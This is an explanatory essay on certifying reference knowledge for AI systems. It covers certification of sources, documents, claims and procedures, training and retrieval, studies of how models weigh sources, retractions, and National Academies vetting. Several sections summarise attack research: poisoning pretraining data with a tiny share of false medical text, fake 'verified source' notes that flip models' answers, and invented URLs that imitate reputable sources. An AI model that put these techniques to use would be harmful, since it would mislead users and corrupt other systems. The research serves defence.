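# Designing trusted institutions to certify reference knowledge for AI systems

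## What would it mean to certify knowledge for AI?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer factual questions using text they absorbed during training, and many also look up documents when someone asks a question. Developers decide which web pages go into the training data, how much weight to give them, and which sites a search tool should prefer. Reference knowledge means the statements, documents or sources that developers want an AI system to treat as a reliable standard for factual answers.

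Certification would move part of that choice to an outside body. NTIA's *proof of claims and trustworthiness*, part of a US government report, quotes a definition in which the body is independent and its criteria exist before the check begins. A certifier of knowledge would check knowledge against published rules and state publicly what meets them. As of December 2026, no such body exists for knowledge in general.

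One could certify the answers instead. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, run four tiers of tests on a model's behaviour and issue a "reliance certificate" for a single recommendation. The "Truthful AI" proposal of 2021 would likewise have institutions judge what AI systems assert. But many answers share the same few foundations, which is a reason to certify the underlying material. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a model passes on information whose justification people established beforehand. That is a fair description of answers about voting rules or a drug's side effects, and a mistake in the material behind them will appear in many conversations.

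### Four things to certify

A certificate could attach to a source (a newspaper, an agency, a web domain), a single document, a single claim, or the procedure that produced the claim. Few published figures exist on what certification costs, but a study from Iceland gives some sense of scale. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a public service that answers questions about the European Union, shortly before a planned referendum on resuming accession talks. An AI model answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of editor-approved articles and once from open web search. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, scored the answers and flagged any cited source they judged unfit.

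Certifying sources takes relatively little work because one judgement about a domain covers every page on it, including pages nobody has written yet. The drawback is that this judgement ignores differences between pages. The model's web answers cited a referendum fact-checking project more often than any other site. The researchers regarded the project as trusted, but reviewers still flagged 10% of the 84 citations to it. They flagged more than half of the citations to a tabloid-style site, so the domain does help predict a page's quality. Certifying by domain would still approve some bad pages on good sites, and presumably exclude some good pages on bad ones.

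To certify documents, somebody has to read each one. The Icelandic reviewers earned about EUR 10.45 per answer, or roughly EUR 5,800 in total if the project paid that rate for all 551 evaluations. A long technical report would cost far more to check than a chatbot's answer. Documents also go out of date. The approved archive held about 670 relevant articles, all from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated them since. Reviewers found that answers from the archive addressed the question only 48.5% of the time, against 91.5% for web search, mostly because the archive had nothing on recent events. Where the archive did cover the question, reviewers judged 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, against 72% for web search. A certificate for a whole document also covers every sentence in it, including any careless ones.

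Certifying individual claims allows the most precision but takes the most work. For each claim, a panel must settle the wording, search for evidence, grade it, record who disagrees, and review the claim when something changes. A single report may contain hundreds of claims. Certifying claims one by one also doesn't catch omissions, and an answer can mislead by leaving something out even when every statement in it is correct.

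The remaining option is to certify the procedure, such as the rules by which an organisation searches for studies, picks its experts and handles their financial interests. The certifier pays for an initial audit and repeat audits, and the certificate covers everything the procedure produces. But a sound procedure can still lead to a wrong conclusion, and an organisation can follow every written rule while choosing a panel whose answer is predictable. A workable certifier would probably combine these options, auditing procedures across a wide field and checking individual claims only for the few statements that people dispute.

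### Where certified material enters an AI system

The earliest point is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from more text than people could feasibly read. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small open model whose pretraining mix contained about 450 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 80% of them from the web. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, that is 450 million documents, and reading each one once at the Icelandic rate would cost about EUR 4.7 billion.

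So developers use software to choose training documents. In a common method, a large language model scores a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to imitate those scores and then grades everything. *OPEN-1B* used a public collection graded this way, keeping only documents that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the collection. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open model, describes the further step of sorting web text into quality bands and repeating the better bands more often. Developers could use a certifier's list of sources or documents to decide which documents to include or how often to repeat them.

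Certification would add a check on truth, which the filters do not measure. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose on all three filters they tried. Depending on the filter, roughly 5% to 7% of the texts crossed the usual admission threshold because of the new style alone. Those percentages are approximate because automated rewriting introduces some errors, but the direction of the effect was the same in all 26 subject areas they examined.

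*Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026) describes a more radical design. Developers would weight training text by category of evidence, and the finished model could assert only what it can trace to an admitted claim or a recorded calculation. It would have to mark anything else as a proposal or leave it out. The designer considers it an open question whether such a model would still write fluently or could compete with one trained on far more text.

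Certified questions and answers seem well suited to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples that follows pretraining. But *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining can make it more likely to state falsehoods with confidence. A certifier's newest findings, which a model most needs, are the most likely to have this effect.

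Chen and colleagues instead grade answers during training. The model writes an answer, a search step fetches related passages from a store of documents, and a second model checks the answer against them. The reward is 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model's behaviour from drifting far from where it started. In long answers, this method cut the rate of false claims by 39.3%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, programming or following instructions.

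The method formally calls for a store of "reliable documents", which in the experiment were up to ten web pages per question from a Google search. A certified library could replace those pages. However, the method penalises the model only for contradicting the documents, so a false statement about a subject the certifier had not covered would still earn full marks, and training would not discourage it.

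Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can base its answer on them. Certified material is easiest to use and correct at this stage, since replacing a document requires no retraining. Developers can restrict the model to a certified library, as the Icelandic service did in one of its two modes. They can also just recommend certified sites to the model, but this is much weaker. In the Icelandic tests, a list of preferred domains raised those domains' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

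Finally, certified claims could serve as the answer key for tests like that of Chen and colleagues, who measured accuracy in long answers by splitting each answer into separate claims and checking every claim against retrieved passages. Even a small certifier could contribute a lot to testing, because a test needs hundreds or thousands of items, while pretraining needs hundreds of millions. The certifier would have to keep some items secret, though, or developers could train their models to the test.

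### One certified claim as a record

To use a certified claim, software needs more than the claim's text and a mark of approval. The example record below takes its evidence from the Icelandic study, but no certifier has issued it, and its rating, dissent, dates and version number are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | Reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web-search answers they checked (65 of 187). |
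| Scope | Answers in Icelandic about the EU, from Google's Gemini models with web search; reviews from May to early July 2026. Does not extend to other languages, subjects or models. |
| Certainty rating | Moderate. One study; reviewers could see which answers came from web search; few answers had more than one reviewer. |
| Evidence | Einarsson and colleagues: 110 flags on 1,088 citations. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from about 28% to 42%. |
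| Dissent | One panel member holds that a partisan outlet can be a proper source on a referendum debate, and would not count flags for partisanship. |
| Date and version | 1 December 2026, version 1.0 |
| Expiry | 1 July 2027, or earlier if the service changes its model |

The scope line is probably the most important part. If the claim were shortened to "a third of AI answers cite bad sources", the same evidence would support almost none of it. The certainty rating is separate from the claim so that a later study can raise or lower it without changing the claim's wording. The expiry date forces a new review, which the 2013 archive never got.

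The dissent is invented, but it is easy to imagine someone disagreeing this way. Two of the cited outlets have audiences that lean nationalist, and the reviewers flagged both. The reviewers may well have been right, since Icelanders in a national survey also rated the heavily flagged outlets low on independence from political interests. An opponent of EU membership could still point out that all five reviewers came from one university faculty and that the foreign ministry paid for the service. The ministry had no part in the evaluation. None of this affects whether 65 out of 187 is the right count.

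### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

A well-known framework separates these complaints. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the policy researcher David Cash and colleagues proposed that science is more likely to influence action when people find it salient, credible and legitimate at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines these terms more fully. Salience is relevance to the choices a user faces. Credibility is whether people believe the technical judgement is sound. Legitimacy is whether they believe the procedure is unbiased and fair to those with differing interests and values.

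All three depend on who is judging. The same assessment can be credible to a state agency and worthless to a farmer who thinks the experts have never seen the local soil. Most people cannot check the science, so they go by who took part, how the work was done, and whether the organisation has been right before. Cash and colleagues argue that if an audience rates information too low on any one of the three, it will ignore that information however well it does on the other two.

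Raising one can also lower another. Cash and colleagues give the example of crop breeding at an international maize and wheat centre. Breeders conventionally kept farmers out of the trials because they feared that involving them would make the experiments impossible to standardise and damage the breeders' credibility with other scientists. The experiments kept their scientific standing, but the resulting crops did not suit local conditions and lacked the taste and storage qualities that farmers wanted. The farmers also did not regard the process as legitimate, because nobody had consulted them. The centre later began testing ways to involve farmers while keeping controlled trials. This evidence comes from case studies, and Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the right balance.

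The Icelandic record has the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding reviewers from both referendum campaigns might make the flags more legitimate to opponents of membership, but researchers might then wonder whether the panel had judged the sources or bargained over them.

Capture, a different failure, is control of a body's judgements by an interest it was meant to be independent of, such as a funder, client, government or faction. A conflict of interest is narrower. It is a stake, financial or otherwise, that could bias one person's judgement or give others good reason to suspect bias. The number of declared conflicts doesn't show whether a body is captured, since a body with many can still reach independent conclusions and a captured one may have none on record.

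Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an institution has been captured or is only suspected of it. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed, official stock estimates used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no comparable way to include the falling catches reported by inshore fishermen. The scientific committee had close ties to the fisheries department, and inshore fishermen saw it as politicised. Cash and colleagues do not establish that anyone controlled the committee's conclusions, but the one-sided data still damaged its standing. The department later opened the process to more participants.

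### What people have proposed so far

The wish for a shared store of checked knowledge is older than language models. Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a form computers could reason with, began in 1984. In 2025 more than 50 researchers met to discuss a successor. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) describe the proposed resource as something like a public utility for verified knowledge, with each item's origin and the context in which it holds. They call the lack of widely available, verifiable general knowledge a critical deficiency. Their plan is mostly about engineering and leaves open who would settle a dispute over what counts as verified.

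*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust, a national body whose trustees would collect text from the internet on the public's behalf and license it to commercial AI developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would check that developers who claim to use only its data do so. Some of the royalties would go to the people whose writing and art the models learn from. The trust would manage access and payment, but it would not rule on whether a page is true. It could require audits of the quality of a model's output as a condition of the licence, which is the closest it comes to certification. The trustees are supposed to represent a wide range of views in society, but the paper postpones the details of governance, which are most of the problem for a certifier.

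*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers governance in more detail, in a proposal for schools. An AI tutor would follow a public knowledge graph, a map of concepts joined by labelled links such as "must be understood before" or "is a common misconception about". Every item would show who contributed it, the evidence for it, and when it was last validated. An academic committee would maintain a "trunk" of settled material, while teachers and local communities kept their own "branches". Bad changes could be rolled back. Nobody has yet run the system, but in the paper's imaginary example, science teachers find that pupils get stuck between two ideas about energy, add two intermediate steps to their branch, test them, and get the change into the trunk.

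When experts continue to disagree, the graph would store their rival versions side by side. That works for a question like the best order in which to teach energy, but much less well for a factual dispute. If the graph has one branch in which a vaccine causes a disease and another in which it does not, whoever selects the branch for a given user makes the decision that the committee avoided. Li and colleagues accept that some communities hold incompatible views and that political pressure can distort technical judgement, but they offer no simple remedy for either.

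Existing certificates, and those designed in detail, cover other things. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* confirms that a developer had the right to use its training data, through a licence, ownership or the public domain. A model trained entirely on false but properly licensed text would qualify. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) has proposed certifying whole AI systems through a self-assessment followed by a check from an accredited independent body. The Forum considers seats for industry and government a capture risk, but also a way to prevent a backlash and rival labels, and proposes giving both a symbolic role.

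## Does a certificate change what an AI system says?

Certification can improve answers only if AI systems treat certified material differently from other material. Developers can partly ensure this, for instance by excluding uncertified pages from a search library. But when a model answers from memory, or reads a certified page alongside others that contradict it, the certificate's effect depends on how the model handles sources.

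### When sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented facts, so that models could not answer from memory. They took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, and changed one attribute at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. They showed a model both versions as tables, which might give different nationalities for the same person, and asked it to pick an answer. They recorded the probability of each answer, first with no sources named and then with an invented source above each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media account. The change in probability shows how much the source affected the model's answer. They ran every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

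All 13 open models, from four developers, favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked government and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media version twice and the government version once, every model switched from the government version to the social media version, even if both copies came from the same account. Repetition by one account moved the probabilities by 30 percentage points on average. Naming two accounts above a single table moved them by only 6, so the models responded to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of accounts. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases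 it did not restore the original ranking. A certified page will usually be one search result among several, so a popular falsehood with many copies could outweigh it.

Results with real news sites were less encouraging. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named site gave a figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and measured how far the model's answer moved. Published reliability scores were available for all 132 sites. A more reliable site moved the answer further than a less reliable one only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. A site's popularity affected the answer about twice as much as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better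 at moving towards true figures but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

The two results are consistent if models rely mainly on information about a source in the prompt and little on anything they may have learned about it in training. The name "Civil Registry" makes a source's standing obvious, but recognizing that one news site has a better record than another takes prior knowledge. If this explanation is right, a certifier can expect a plain label beside the text to have more effect than a list of approved sites in the training data.

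Labelling a claim as verified can greatly change what a model says, which is dangerous when the claim is false. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the correct answers to the wrong one. It did not have this effect on the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five models where they varied the wording, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and the word "verified" had the most. No one had verified the answers, and anyone who can add text to a model's input can make the same claim. The software around the model would therefore have to check that a certificate is genuine, perhaps with a digital signature, before the model sees it.

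Labels do not always have this effect. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models judging a proposed answer rated it about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt named the model itself as the author. The models corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparison, whichever author the prompt named.

### What a model can learn about sources in training

A label in a prompt affects a model only while it is answering. Ideally, the model would also learn more from certified text during training, and there is some evidence that this can happen.

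In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the aliases, mixed with definitions stating which alias stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for definitions that didn't.

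In the next stage, the model trained only on new definitions about new people, and only the strings indicated which definitions to rely on. Afterwards, it answered questions about people whose definitions carried the first string more accurately than questions about the others. Earlier training had changed how much the model learned from each kind of definition. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, "implicit" because nobody designed the training procedure to produce it.

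The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew with the size of the model. It weakened when the researchers made the strings less reliable indicators of truth. Puzzlingly, in a more direct test, definitions with a brand-new string did better than those with the reliable one. But the strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned their value from the surrounding data. If a certifier stamped poor documents, models would presumably learn to discount the stamp.

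Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried something similar at the scale of ordinary pretraining. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) trained on 160 billion tokens this way and averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so adding the domains reduced the data needed by a third.

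Putting a web address in front of a question also affected the trained model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 7.3 points higher with the address of a trivia site than with that of 4chan, a message board with a reputation for offensive content. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com worked too, which again shows how easily someone could imitate a reputable source.

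These tests measured general ability, and none showed a certified source prevailing over an uncertified one on a disputed fact. Gao and colleagues also found that replacing the addresses with random strings gave the same score, 56.7, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together. When they kept only address endings such as ".org", the score fell to 56.2. These results weaken the case for a simple certified-or-not label, which would sort the whole web into two groups.

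Later work disagrees about whether quality labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining and quality scores did not, although the scores were useful for steering the finished model. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained. Labels may also have a drawback. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring the context from a short prompt. On this evidence, a graded certificate, with something like the certainty ratings in the Icelandic example, is more likely to help than a pass-or-fail one.

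### How little false text does harm

Even a model that favours certified text has also learned from the rest of its training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical text in a copy of the Pile, a widely used training collection. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false text made up 0.001% of the data and that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change, which NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes as unexpected.

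For the 450 billion tokens used to train *OPEN-1B*, the same share would be 4.5 million tokens, or about 4,500 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Even if a developer drew 99% of its text from certified sources, the remaining 1% would be a thousand times as large as those 4,500 documents. Certifying sources for pretraining therefore offers little protection against someone who plants falsehoods.

Checking the model's answers worked better. Alber and colleagues compared them with a curated biomedical knowledge graph and caught 91.9% of the harmful responses. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A certified library could be used the same way in other fields, but software that flagged every statement missing from the library would also flag new discoveries.

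### When a certifier withdraws its approval

A certifier can revoke a certificate quickly, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the certified material. Retracted scientific papers, which journals usually withdraw because of serious problems, show how hard it is to take back published information.

Thelwall (2026, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*) asked three open models without internet access about 161 retracted papers that had drawn unusual public attention. The journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, often explaining that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. When they did recognise a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of answers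 about sound papers.

Models also keep repeating the findings of retracted papers. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether claims from retracted papers were true. ChatGPT called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in almost two-thirds of its replies, and false in 1%. Some of those claims may well be true, since a journal can retract a paper for its methods or ethics without anyone disproving the conclusion, but a reader would still want to know about the retraction.

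Retraining is in principle the most thorough remedy, but it is also the least practical. A developer would have to remove the paper, find the news stories and later articles that repeat it, and train the model again. Only adding the retraction notice to the next training run may achieve little, since Thelwall thinks his models had probably been trained on news of these retractions several times already.

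Retrieval avoids the retraining, but somebody has to tell the library's operator about the withdrawal. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025, asking each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight papers. Three research tools (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did so for none, and their topic overviews included the retracted paper without a warning in 6 to 8 of the 15 cases. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how Elicit, another research tool, missed a retraction while linking to a copy of the paper stamped as retracted on every page. None of these studies covers a model from the second half of 2026, so the best systems may handle retractions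 better now.

The third remedy is to check when the model answers. Software can compare every source the model is about to cite with a current list of withdrawals, and drop or flag any match. An exact lookup is better than asking the model. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that when Metze and colleagues asked chatbots to pick out retracted papers, some replies called a paper "worth double-checking", which Metze considered useless in practice. A lookup catches only what the answer cites, so if the model repeats a withdrawn finding from memory, the software would have to check the claim itself, as Alber and colleagues did.

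How a certifier words a withdrawal may matter too. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models four-option questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was, for example, C. Even the dog's hint made the models more likely to choose C. The researchers then told the models how often the source was right. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 25%, which is pure guessing, that factor is 1, so the hint should change nothing. At 0%, the model should rule out the hinted answer.

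In both models that Guo and colleagues tested this way, the hinted answer became more likely at 25% and even at 0%. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. But a hint that the answer was *not* C did make the models less likely to choose C. These models had only two or three billion parameters, and larger ones may respond more to warnings. Still, it is safer for a certifier to publish a correction of the claim as well as remove the source from its list, and for a developer to keep withdrawn text out of the prompt.

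### When should the source count?

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) argues that, for most claims, a model should consider who approved a text as well as what it says. Someone who distrusts the certifier may object that the model should judge only what the text says, a policy Loi supports for some claims.

Loi starts from evidence that models already take account of a statement's source, but do so badly. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate 4,800 statements under ten attributions. In one example Loi cites, a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence got 85% agreement with no author given and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China", because the model associated such a person with support for the Chinese government.

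Loi then preregistered a follow-up study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*. He showed five chat systems and one automated evaluator six short policy arguments under the names of different organisations, and collected 2,976 ratings of the arguments' strength on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 under CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 under College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names.

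Only one of the arguments gained from the College Republicans name, whereas a general preference for that organisation should have helped both. Loi's preferred explanation is that the rating fell when the argument was unexpected from the organisation, although he has not isolated this as the cause. The effect was small in GPT-4o and in the evaluator. In an earlier, exploratory audit, he found that one conversation with Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a statement that only the reasoning should count, and another with a statement that considering the source is very important. The model's responses included no explanation of when each rule applied.

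Loi's own rule depends on whether the reader can check the claim. Anyone competent can check a proof, so the author's name adds nothing. Most of what a model reads is testimony, such as a report of what went on inside an institution, and there the author's expertise, access, motives and risk in speaking are all evidence. When a tobacco executive admits a health risk, the admission may deserve extra weight, provided that the executive really made it and had something to lose. Many texts mix checkable claims with testimony, and Loi wants models to assess the parts separately. They should also distinguish between the quality of an argument, the credibility of its source, and the chance that someone has attributed it falsely. GPT-6 Sol's written assessment questioned whether CODEPINK would have made the national-security argument, which is a reasonable doubt about the attribution but not a flaw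 in the argument.

In the Icelandic record, a model with the reviewers' data can count the 65 flagged answers itself. But it has to rely largely on the reviewers' testimony that they were right to flag those answers, so a certificate could add something there.

Loi thinks a list of rules fixed in advance, such as set weights for expertise or for statements against interest, would never end, because the consequences of dissent differ so much between institutions. He wants models to give reasons that users can challenge, and he rejects what he calls the Platonic approach, in which a claim earns belief because an approved institution has certified it. His objection would apply to a certifier whose certificate ended the discussion, but perhaps not to one that published its evidence and dissents along with the certificate. Loi accepts that two systems following his norms could reach different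 judgements. That inconsistency may be hard to accept for a developer who wants every user to get the same answer about a vaccine.

### What a certificate can change at each stage

In pretraining, a certificate can change the mix of documents and perhaps how much a model learns from each. Fine-tuning can change how the model treats sources. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as though a repeated claim had appeared only once. Before the training, a government source had an advantage of 3.4 points over a social media account, while repetition shifted the result by 33.2 points. After the training, and with a prompt about credibility, the government source's advantage rose to 9.1 points and the effect of repetition fell to 7.2. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect extended to kinds of source that were not in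 them. Developers could probably train a model to give weight to certificates in a similar way.

Developers who want a model to heed certificates would have to be careful not to make it gullible. Kumar and Chopra found a pattern of internal activity in open models that accompanies appeals to authority. Suppressing this pattern made the models much less likely to follow a false "verified" note in four of five cases, with no measurable loss on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Presumably, suppressing it would also make them less responsive to a genuine certificate.

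A certificate has its most direct effect when the system retrieves sources. A closed library keeps out unchecked claims and reduces the risk that the model will retrieve a web page containing hidden instructions. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this risk is often more pressing than poisoned training data. Developers who mix certified and uncertified pages should at least merge the duplicates. They can also have the model rate each source's reliability before it answers, one of the simple instructions that Ashkinaze and colleagues tried with some success.

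How a model responds to labels doesn't affect testing, because the tester decides which answers count as correct. The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned did as well as ever on the usual benchmarks, but a certifier with its own unpublished medical questions might have detected the poisoning.

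## How do the US National Academies vet contested evidence?

Governments and courts already ask expert institutions to settle disputed questions of fact, so a certifier could build on their procedures. In the United States, the most prominent such institution is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Congress founded the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government, and the academies for engineering and medicine came later. The medical academy also drew up criteria that YouTube uses to identify health sources. The Academies are private, although federal agencies pay for much of their work. Their best-known product is the consensus report, a single text that all members of an expert panel accept, though members may record dissent.

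### From a question to a report

A study usually begins when a federal agency has a question and money to spend on it. The agency and the Academies agree on a written statement of task, which limits what the panel may address. From then on the sponsor should have no influence. The National Academies' *Process* page promises full autonomy from sponsors and donors in developing advice.

The sponsor still helps choose the question, and that choice can be contentious. One example is a study of extreme weather attribution, the research that estimates how much climate change contributed to a particular heat wave or storm. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation gave nearly $100,000 for the study in 2023. The government's weather and ocean agency, NOAA, also helped fund it, as did two charities and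 an investment banker. The Foundation said in its announcement that the study might "inform legal and financial consequences". Dozens of lawsuits accuse fossil fuel companies of contributing to disasters, so the study was politically sensitive before anyone had joined the panel.

Finding that panel took more than a year. Members serve without pay and do not represent their employers. The Academies post the proposed names with short biographies, invite public comments, and look for a balance of expertise and viewpoints. Their policy defines a conflict of interest as an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. A person with a conflict cannot serve unless the Academies decide that the panel needs them and disclose the conflict publicly. The Academies accept bias, meaning a strong opinion or a public commitment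 to one side, if other members offset it. A scientist who has argued for genetically modified crops can therefore join a panel on them, while one who owns shares in a seed company normally cannot.

The rule is harder to apply to people who work for advocacy groups. On 4 November 2024, the day the attribution panel first met in private, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected to two of its members. Pielke works at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Both members worked with organisations whose leaders had publicly supported climate lawsuits. One was Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group. An oil industry website repeated the objection on 2 January 2025, and the Academies removed Merner the same day. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Academies were enforcing their rule late or giving in to pressure. Publishing a short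 reason for each removal would help people tell the difference.

Another member, the law professor Monica Sanders, had resigned in November because she feared that political opponents would target the panel. She was consulting on a climate case and worried that public records requests would expose both the panel's work and her own. Argus Insight, an opposition research firm, later sent at least nine such requests to public universities where panel members worked.

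Panels hear from outsiders in open sessions but deliberate in private. Privacy lets members change their minds or concede a point without doing so publicly, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing which arguments lost and why. This privacy is incomplete. An Academies lawyer told a Colorado official that the panel's deliberative records were confidential, but Argus obtained hundreds of pages of internal material through its requests. One agenda included the question of how the study could "contribute to the application of attribution science" in litigation. That fits the purpose the National Science Foundation had announced, but an oil company's lawyer could reasonably ask whether the panel had taken a side.

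The draft then goes to outside reviewers, whose identities are hidden from the panel during the review. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the final report but do not disclose who made which comment. The panel must answer every comment in writing, though it can reject any of them. The report cannot be released until separate monitors find the answers adequate, and the sponsor has no right to demand changes. A panel member who still disagrees can publish a dissent in the report. Few do, perhaps because the panels really agree or because they soften the wording until everyone can sign.

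Staff also check the references, but errors can survive that check. In November 2026, the Academies postponed a report about correcting and retracting scientific papers because some of its citations gave authors the wrong first names. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that policy already required staff to verify every citation, and that they had done so for this report earlier in the year. Staff checked all the citations again and found that the cited papers were real and relevant. They also ran the text through an AI detector, which flagged nothing. The report came out on 24 November, five days late.

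### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs panels that advise federal agencies. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that the Act covered a committee of the Academies. Later that year Congress exempted the Academies from most of the Act and added section 15, which sets lighter rules for them.

Under section 15, an agency may not use advice from a panel that the Academies created under an agreement with an agency unless the panel was free of federal management or control. The Academies must also certify that they met several requirements:

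- They publish the names and biographies of members and give the public a reasonable opportunity to comment, before the appointments if practicable.
- They make their "best efforts" to keep out members with relevant conflicts, except where a conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it promptly.
- They make the same efforts to ensure that the panel is fairly balanced and that the report reflects their independent judgement.
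- They generally open meetings at which the panel gathers information from outsiders, and make available the written material those outsiders submit.
- They publish brief summaries of closed meetings, the final report (with exceptions such as classified material), and the names of the main outside reviewers.

The Academies decide for themselves what counts as fair balance. The conflict rule covers individual panel members but not gifts to the institution, and section 15 does not apply to studies the Academies fund with their own money. The Academies voluntarily go further than the section requires. The National Academies' *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record* page says that its consensus projects follow procedures designed to comply with section 15.

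### Undisclosed ties and the Sackler money

In 2016 a 20-member panel of the Academies reported that it had found no good evidence that genetically engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. In a 2017 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab concluded that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts of interest, such as patents or industry research funding, and that the report disclosed none of them. They also described financial ties between the Academies and the industry.

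The Academies replied that every member had complied with their conflict policy and that Krimsky and Schwab had substituted their own definition. Both sides could be right, because a policy can permit a tie that a reasonable reader would still want to know about. Krimsky and Schwab did not show that the ties had changed the panel's conclusion, but disclosure would have let readers consider that possibility. A certifier could avoid much of this argument by publishing every relevant tie, including those it considers harmless, and explaining which ones disqualify a member.

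Donations from the Sackler family raised a problem that no rule about panel members would have solved. Some of the family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the National Academy of Sciences had accepted about $19 million from Sackler donors since 2000, while the Academies were advising the government on pain and opioids. The Academies said that none of the money had paid for their advice on opioids. In January 2024 the Academy asked a court in Washington for permission to use the funds, by then worth about $30 million, for other purposes and to drop the Sackler name.

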